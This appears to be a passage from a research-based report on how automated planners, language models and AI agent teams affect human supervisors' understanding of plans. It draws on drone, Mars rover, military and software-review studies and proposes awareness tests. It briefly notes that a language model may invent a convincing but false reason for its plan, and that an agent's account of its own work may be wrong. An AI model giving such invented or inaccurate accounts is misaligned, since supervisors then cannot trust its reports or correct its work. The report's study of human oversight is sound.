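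The evidence is weaker than it appears from these figures. The statistical tests treated the 60 missions as if a different person had done each one, but each person did two. Both measures also depended on dealing with messages, so they would favour anyone with time to spare, and people who could combine goals did answer some messages faster. Relabelling a target requires only local knowledge, about that one target. The experiment is some evidence that setting goals keeps people informed, but little evidence that it teaches them how the parts of a plan interact.

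Designers may also be able to get part of the benefit just by keeping the current goals on the screen. The three groups combined relabelled targets more accurately in the mission with changing orders (p = 0.013). Clare and colleagues could not tell whether the new orders guided people or merely reminded them of their goals, but if a reminder is enough, the display could provide it.

In the drone service, adjustable goals could reveal the clash if the planner accounts for the pad. Asking for B to deliver as early as possible would make D late, while asking for no late deliveries would make B wait. A dispatcher who tries both can see that speeding up B delays D.

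The version with one goal at a time shows how this design can go wrong. Its users changed the goal an average of 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for people who could combine goals. Three of its ten users also destroyed a target while their orders forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did (p ≈ 0.03, exact test on these counts). To do so, they must have selected destruction as the goal and then approved the launch. But this group found the most targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the orders made searching the top priority. A single adjustable goal may work well when the job has only one goal.

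Operators may also like having control more than they benefit from it. People who could combine goals were the most confident and rated their own performance highest, but they did not perform significantly better. Clare and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned drone missions in advance. They preferred the version that gave them the most control over the weights, but the best plans, judged by target value and mission time, came from a version that gave them none. The participants may have had other goals, such as avoiding risk. An operator who keeps changing the settings until the plan looks right is a clear sign of trouble. One participant wrote of having to "trick it into doing things".

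### Leaving people part of the planning

People can set the goals and leave all the planning to the software. Designers can instead divide the planning between people and the software, and which decisions people keep matters a great deal.

In 2011, Cummings and colleagues tested a decentralised planner, in which no single computer plans for the whole fleet. Each vehicle bids for a task according to how much it would improve the vehicle's own plan, and the task goes to the highest bidder. People decided which tasks to include and where to search, and could see the effect of adding a task before they approved a plan. The software assigned the tasks to vehicles.

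According to the paper's summary, people guiding the planner improved system performance by up to 50%. That figure applies only to the number of targets found and depends on an unusual comparison. Of the 31 participants, only nine followed the instruction to look at a new plan whenever prompted. Cummings and colleagues compared these nine, who changed about 30% of the proposed plans, with one person who accepted every plan and never added a search area on their own initiative. The nine always found at least 20% more targets. They also covered up to 30% more area when the prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but not when they came every two minutes. They did no better at tracking or destroying targets.

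The nine had already outperformed the other 22 participants, so the comparison can't show whether an average operator improves on the planner alone. It also didn't measure awareness. People would not have learned much about couplings from this division of work anyway, because the bidding handled those. A dispatcher in the same position would choose the deliveries and leave the charging order to the drones, and could do this for years without learning that B and D compete for the pad.

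The American space agency NASA left people more of the plan's structure to work out. Its rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004, and every Martian day a team on Earth had to plan the next day's activities. Scientists deliberately asked for more observations than a rover had the resources to make. The person who fitted them together used a program called MAPGEN, which Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, describe from the developers' side. It offered three amounts of help:

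- "Plan all" produced a complete plan automatically.
- "Plan selected goals" added the observations that the user had picked to the existing plan.
- "Place selected goals" put one activity as close as possible to a time chosen by the user.

Users rarely chose full planning, although its plans included a nearly optimal number of observations. The plans had no intuitive structure, and the human planner had to explain and defend the plan at a meeting of scientists and mission specialists before it was sent to the rover. Users preferred to add a few observations at a time, which let them understand the plan as it grew. Repeating this produced a result similar to that of full planning, so users don't seem to have given up much by working this way.

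This is operational experience without any measurements of awareness, and people avoided "plan all" partly because its plans ignored preferences that nobody had managed to encode, as well as because they wanted to understand the plan. But they made this choice while operating real rovers on tight deadlines. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) reports that the program was still in daily use after more than two years, and that its lessons influenced the planning system for the next rover mission. The approval meeting probably also helped keep people informed, because someone who expects to answer questions about a plan has a reason to find out how it fits together, whatever the software.

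MAPGEN also let users drag an activity along the timeline while the program moved other activities to keep the plan valid. A dispatcher with such a tool would see that B and D are linked, because dragging B's charging slot would push D's slot along as well. But if the software has put B before D, dragging B later only makes D later, and the dispatcher may never discover that letting D go first solves the problem. Bresina and colleagues therefore added a second kind of move, which temporarily ignored orderings that the program had chosen arbitrarily. Any tool that enforces constraints should show users which ones are physically necessary, such as B having to wait for the pad, and which are only the program's choice, such as B going first.

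Leaving people more to do doesn't always improve their awareness. In *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*, Aldridge, Errico and colleagues had 22 people move four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation. In one condition, people placed a waypoint for every robot at each of three lines. In the other, they placed one waypoint per line and the robots kept formation automatically. People answered 93% of the awareness questions correctly with one waypoint per line, and 88% with four (p = 0.02). The questions were all yes-or-no, so correcting for guessing widens the gap to about 86% versus 75%.

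Aldridge and colleagues learned little about global awareness, because the mission was a straight line across flat ground and the questions included whether there was water on the map and whether the team had five robots. But the result makes sense, since placing four waypoints in a wedge takes attention and reveals almost nothing about the plan. Designers should leave people the decisions that show how parts of the plan depend on each other and automate the ones that only add clicks. In the drone service, the software would draw the routes and the dispatcher would choose the charging order.

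This arrangement takes time. The Mars team had up to 19.5 hours for its whole daily process, whereas the dispatcher may have ten minutes. The arrangement is failing if people start accepting the whole plan at once, or if they build it in pieces without checking how each new piece affects the earlier ones.

### Explaining the plan

When people can't help plan, the software can at least show them the reasons for its choices. The argument for this is based largely on what operators ask for. Hanson and colleagues, cited by Clare and colleagues, found that people scheduling several drones with an algorithm wanted to know the reasons for its recommendations. Clare's own participants could compare plans, try changes and in most cases adjust the goals, yet one of those with the most control still felt that much of the decision-making was hidden. People trusted the planner less when a plan did not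 look logical, whatever the plan's real quality.

These complaints show that controls and previews alone don't make a planner transparent, but they aren't evidence that explanations would raise awareness. The interface suggests that operators weren't told why the planner rejected a task. If an operator asked the planner to include a task it couldn't fit in, the task simply popped back out, whether the cause was a lack of time, a lack of fuel, or a conflict with more important tasks. An operator who knew the cause would have learned something about the plan and known whether to ask again later.

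The most useful explanation for global awareness is one that compares the plan with an alternative. A dispatcher who sees B waiting beside an empty pad might read any of these:

1. "This plan scores 94 out of 100."
2. "B is waiting for the pad."
3. "B is waiting because charging it first would make D two minutes late."

Only the third shows the dispatcher the coupling and its consequence. It also provides the answer that dispatchers are most likely to lose the ability to work out themselves when the planner sets the order.

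Explanations take time to read, and they can be no better than the planner's model. If the model leaves out the pad, the explanations will too, and clear reasons for everything else may make the omission harder to suspect. People can also repeat an explanation without understanding it. An assessor can check their understanding by changing a detail, for example by asking whether B would still need to wait if D had 15 minutes of slack instead of five. A dispatcher who has understood the explanation will say no, because D could wait seven minutes and still be on time.

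### Help that comes when people fall behind

Adaptive automation takes over part of the work only when the operator seems to need help. In principle, the operator then stays involved for most of the shift and gets relief when the workload is too high.

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) reports two experiments on this idea, each with 16 young adults. Participants supervised one aircraft and one ground vehicle in five-minute missions. They identified targets, dealt with obstacles, answered radio calls, and pressed a key if they noticed a symbol move on the map. The first experiment had no automation and was used to set the difficulty. In the second, software could take over identifying targets halfway through the mission. It always did so in the fixed condition, but in the adaptive condition it did so only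 if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the map changes so far. The trigger was therefore poor performance on one task, which may or may not reflect a high workload.

| | No automation | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed in the second half | 23% | 43% | 58% |
| Awareness questions right in the second half | 30% | 58% | 66% |
| Workload rating out of 100 | 43 | 33 | 24 |

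Adaptive and fixed automation both beat no automation on all three measures. Adaptive automation also beat fixed automation on map changes and workload, but not significantly on the awareness questions. The paper reports the gain in map changes as 54% in one place and 34% in another, and its percentages support the lower figure.

The adaptive version's advantage of 15 percentage points is hard to explain. Nearly everyone missed enough map changes to trigger the automation, which stayed off in only four of 64 missions. In the other 60, people got the same help at the same moment as in the fixed condition, so selective help can hardly account for the difference. People without automation scored only 30% on the yes-or-no awareness questions, below the 50% expected from blind guessing. Many questions must have gone unanswered, so the scores partly reflect who had time to reply.

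The experiment also differs from automated planning in two important ways. The software recognised targets while people handled the ground vehicle's route, and once it had taken over, it kept the task until the mission ended. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore did not test what happens when people get a task back, which is the risky moment for a dispatcher. Suppose the planner takes over the charging order during a busy spell and returns it ten minutes later. The dispatcher now has a plan they did not make and does not know why B is waiting at an empty pad.

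A safer version would follow the experiment more closely by taking over side tasks, such as sending arrival times to the clinics, and leaving the charging order to the dispatcher. If the software has to take over the order too, it should give the dispatcher a short list of what it changed and why. Designers should worry if operators undo the software's changes soon after a handover, or if the software takes over so often that operators have in practice stopped planning.

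### Software that watches for clashes

The last option is to have software keep track of the mission and alert the operator when something important changes, an approach sometimes called computational situation awareness. It copies the three levels of human awareness. The software records the position and state of every vehicle, looks for relationships that matter, and projects them forward. For the drones, one rule might be:

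> If two drones' times on the pad overlap, and the resulting wait is longer than the second drone's slack, alert the dispatcher.

In the planted conflict described earlier, the software would raise the alert as soon as the headwind delayed B. The dispatcher would then have 20 minutes to hold B back, even if they had not been watching the pad.

The rules cover only the couplings that somebody thought of, which is another reason to draw up the list of global items carefully. If nobody has written a rule about two drones needing the same landing site, the software won't issue an alert, and a dispatcher who is used to good alerts may assume that nothing is wrong. Letting dispatchers add their own alerts would help, because they learn about new couplings during the shift.

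People also have to respond to the alerts. In the decentralised planner experiment, the software flashed a button and played a sound whenever it had a better plan, and fewer than a third of the participants reliably responded as instructed. Those prompts came at fixed intervals and often offered only a modest improvement. Alerts about real clashes should be rarer and more valuable, but dispatchers would soon learn to ignore them if every overlap, including harmless ones, triggered an alert.

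A flashing alert can also make people miss other changes. In the first experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people noticed 35% of the movements on the map while they were identifying targets, but only 13% of those that coincided with a flashing request from the ground vehicle. People were doing different tasks in the two cases, so the flash may not account for the whole difference. Still, it would be sensible to show the alert on the pad timeline, where the dispatcher needs to look anyway.

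The wording of an alert affects what dispatchers learn from it. "D will be late" gives them the outcome, "B and D both need the pad from 14:28" gives them the coupling, and "Hold B" lets them act correctly without knowing either. A command is fastest in an emergency, but a dispatcher who only receives commands will not know what to do when the alerts stop. The manager can check for this by switching off the alerts in a simulation and adding a clash. If fewer dispatchers notice it than did before the alerts were introduced, the software has replaced their awareness of the pad instead of supporting it.

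## When the planner is a language model or a team of AI agents

A language model is a program that has been trained on a large amount of text and can respond to instructions in ordinary words. An AI agent is a language model that can also act, for example by running software or sending messages, and several agents can share a job. Agents work differently from the conventional planners in most of the earlier experiments, which affects what their supervisor can know.

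### What changes for the supervisor

The designer of a conventional planner decides what the parts of a plan are. In the drone service, each part is one drone's route, and this doesn't change from day to day. A team of agents told to get supplies to the clinics on time can decide for itself how to divide the work. It might assign an agent to each drone, or assign one to the flights, one to the charging pad and one to the clinics. A dispatcher who reads every agent's report could know what each has done without knowing where one agent's work depends on another's. This favours narrowing, in which people keep local awareness but lose global awareness.

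It also makes questions harder to sort. If one agent manages the pad, the clash between drones B and D is entirely within that agent's work, but the dispatcher still has to combine two drones' schedules to understand it. The assessor should therefore define the parts by the job, so that each drone is a part in this case, and keep the same parts however the agents divide the work.

Agents can also redivide the work while doing it. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, argue that supervisory control relies on a fixed allocation of tasks and adapts poorly to unforeseen events. They also point out that providers regularly update their models, so a supervisor's experience of a system can go out of date. Redividing the work and updating the models both make general loss more likely, because the supervisor's knowledge of the parts becomes outdated along with knowledge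 of the links between them.

A language model also has no fixed objective function that people can inspect. A conventional planner's formula may be hard to understand, but someone can look it up, and the same inputs usually produce the same plan. A language model can respond differently to the same request, which makes sensitivity analysis less reliable. Suppose the dispatcher delays B by five minutes, asks for a new plan, and finds that D will be late. The delay might be the cause, or the model might have planned differently this time. To find out, the dispatcher would have to repeat the request several times both with and without the delay. This again favours narrowing, since the dispatcher can read each route but can't easily learn how one affects another.

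On the other hand, the dispatcher can ask a language model in plain words why B is waiting beside an empty pad. A correct answer would favour relief, in which automation improves global awareness. But Tsamados and colleagues list made-up information among these models' known faults, and an invented reason for B's wait could sound as convincing as the real one.

Finally, supervisors often see only finished pieces of work, such as a booking or a block of code, which they approve or send back. Approving pieces one at a time encourages narrowing by directing attention to each piece. If pieces arrive faster than anyone can read them, general loss is more likely. Relief is possible if the pieces need so little checking that supervisors have time to study how they fit together.

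Tsamados and colleagues conclude that people and AI systems should share control as a team, instead of relying on human supervision alone. They reviewed earlier research and did not test anyone's situation awareness, so they give reasons to expect it to decline but can't show how much or in what way.

### The Air Force's planning sprints

In April 2025 the US Air Force began a series of two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Developers build planning tools on site, and air battle managers, who direct forces during combat, try them in a simulated battle. The published accounts mention language models and agentic AI but don't identify which tools used them, so some of the results may concern conventional software.

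Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that crews first handled a scenario without the tools, then a similar one with them. Average decision time fell to a seventh, and the software generated three times as many valid solutions as the people did. Because crews always worked without the tools first, practice could explain part of the gain in speed, but probably not all of it.

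The second sprint, in July 2025, was about matching weapons to targets. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Roth and Schulte's pilots may have stayed better informed when they could flick through a list of solutions, but nobody can compare 300 solutions by flicking through them.

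In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude says one mistake in these plans might be choosing an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. This mistake is local, because a person can spot it by looking at one attack. It would become global if cloud ruled out infrared weapons for several attacks and there were too few weapons of another kind for all of them. A crew that checked each attack separately could catch the unsuitable weapon but miss the shortage.

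The third sprint, in September 2025, covered complete courses of action, including routes, timing and supporting aircraft. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes, while the software took less than a minute. Of the plans people produced, 48% were viable, compared with 97% for the best software tool. Comparing the best tool with typical human performance somewhat favors the software.

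The organisers also had to introduce weather effects, such as airfield closures, by hand because of limits in the simulation. Closing an airfield affects every plan that uses it, so these closures could have served as planted conflicts if someone had just recorded which of the affected plans the crews noticed.

In May 2026, a larger experiment called MASH linked the three functions. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that each simulation tested three tools from different teams, one for each function. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) adds that a shared interface looked the same whichever company's software was running. This makes the tools easier to use, but it may also hide where one tool's work ends and the next one's begins. If the first tool misjudges a target, the other two could build a consistent plan based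 on that mistake.

One captain said his team could complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that a single tasking used to take. Each tasking then gets about ten minutes, and someone has to track the interactions among more of them.

A photograph in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) shows researchers analysing operators' workload at another sprint in July 2026. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes the research lead, Elizabeth Frost, as saying that a well-designed team can "free up an operator's cognitive resources". But lower workload doesn't show that people use those resources to understand the plan. None of these accounts gives an awareness score, so they can't show what happened to local or global understanding.

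### Fifty-two programmers and a quiz

Researchers have tested people's knowledge more directly in programming. A large program is like a plan with many parts, because changing one part can break another that depends on it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers on Trio, an unfamiliar code library for running several operations at once. After a warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Half could use a chat assistant, based on the 2024 model GPT-4o, that could write all the code correctly if asked.

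Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It had 14 questions worth 27 points, covering debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin revised it over several versions and made sure no question revealed the answer to another.

The AI group scored 17% lower (p = 0.010) and did not finish significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% for the three in which people stayed mentally engaged, for example by asking for explanations, and from 24% to 39% for the other three. But the AI group had only 26 people, so each average comes from just a few people. People also chose how to use the assistant, and the more capable or curious ones may have asked for more explanations.

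Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior. But 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years, so the result does not apply only to beginners.

The experiment supports the idea that people learn by trying things that fail, since Shen and Tamkin attribute the higher scores of the group without AI to encountering and fixing errors on their own. It also partly addresses a question left open by the Moon planner experiment, where people with more automation spent less time on the task. Here the two groups' times did not differ significantly, so less total time is unlikely to explain the AI group's lower scores. But some people in that group spent over 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant, which left less time for the code.

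Shen and Tamkin did not measure local and global understanding separately. A conceptual question can be about a single feature of Trio, while a debugging question may require comparing several parts of a program. Someone with the original answers could sort them into local and global, but would still learn little about global awareness, because the two tasks were independent and there was no larger program to keep track of. The quiz also tested knowledge of a tool, and a tool changes much more slowly than the state of a plan.

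### More code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI changed the work of a whole company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before it takes effect. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

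| | Before the target | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed | 35 | 61 |
| Reviewed by another person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

AI may not account for the whole increase in output. After adjusting for changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues estimated that using AI raised a developer's output by 46%.

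The company's number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but its number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that no other person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. If the totals and shares have the same baseline, the number of these pull requests rose about ninefold.

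This pattern fits general loss better than narrowing, because people looked at a smaller share of the parts and also had more parts to connect. But He and colleagues did not test anyone's local or global understanding. A silent reviewer may have read the change carefully and found nothing to add. Developers may also have spent more time thinking about the whole system, which pull requests would not record.

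The available measures of quality did not worsen. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, He and colleagues counted only follow-ups by the same developer, in the same repository (a store for a project's code), within 7 or 14 days. They would have missed a change that broke something in another repository or that another developer had to repair. The company had over 1,000 repositories by 2026, so there were many places where such problems could have occurred.

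*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses review as a stand-in for human attention in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it.

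For "fleet operators", a group whose work shows stronger signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30%. But it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so more than half of the gap between them and other contributors predates the agents. Review rates can show that nobody looked at a change, but not whether reviewers understood the change itself or its effects on the rest of the program.

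### Questions for someone who supervises agents

None of these 2025 and 2026 studies measured local and global understanding separately. Assessors could measure each with the same kind of paired questions as for the drone dispatcher.

Suppose an engineer supervises several agents that maintain the drone service's software. The flight module sends times in universal time, which in summer is an hour behind local time, but the booking module reads them as local time. When a drone is due at the pad at 14:20, the flight module sends 13:20, and the booking module books the pad an hour early. Agent 1 corrects the fault by making the flight module send local time. Agent 3, working separately, makes the booking module add an hour. Either change alone would solve the problem, but if the engineer approves both, the system will book the pad an hour late.

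The assessor could freeze the work after the engineer has approved both changes, and ask:

| Level | Local question | Global question |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which agent changed the booking module? *Agent 3* | Which two modules did agents change to correct the same fault? *Flight and booking* |
| Comprehension | What time does the flight module now send for a drone due at 14:20? *14:20* | For what time will the system book the pad? *15:20* |
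| Projection | If you withdraw agent 1's change, what time will the flight module send? *13:20* | If you withdraw agent 1's change, for what time will the system book the pad? *14:20* |

The parts here are the modules, so the local and global labels would stay the same if a single agent took over both.

Agents are easier to pause than drones in flight, so the assessor may be able to run a freeze test during real work. The engineer should not be able to chat with the agents during the freeze, because the test would then partly measure what the agents can answer. A separate test with chat available would show whether the engineer can find the problem when prompted. The answer key should come from running the combined program, because an agent's description of its own work may be wrong.

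Two engineers who give agents the same instructions may end up with different programs. The assessor can make their answers comparable by recording one run and having every engineer review it. But the engineers then can't steer the agents, and steering may be how they normally learn about the couplings. Live runs let the engineers steer, but the assessor must write separate questions for each program.

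There is also no obvious manual condition for comparison, since one person can't write as much code as several agents. One alternative is to have one group of engineers divide the work among the agents and let the agents divide it in a second group, with both groups reviewing the same number of changes. If the second group had similar local scores but lower global scores, this would be evidence that leaving the division to agents causes narrowing. To test for general loss, the assessor could increase the number of changes per hour and see whether both scores fall.

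The two corrections would also work as a planted conflict, as long as no automatic test of the combined program reveals the fault. Each correction looks right when reviewed alone, so the engineer has to connect them to know that one should wait. As in the drone version, the assessor should ask about the modules and what the engineer noticed only after the test is over.
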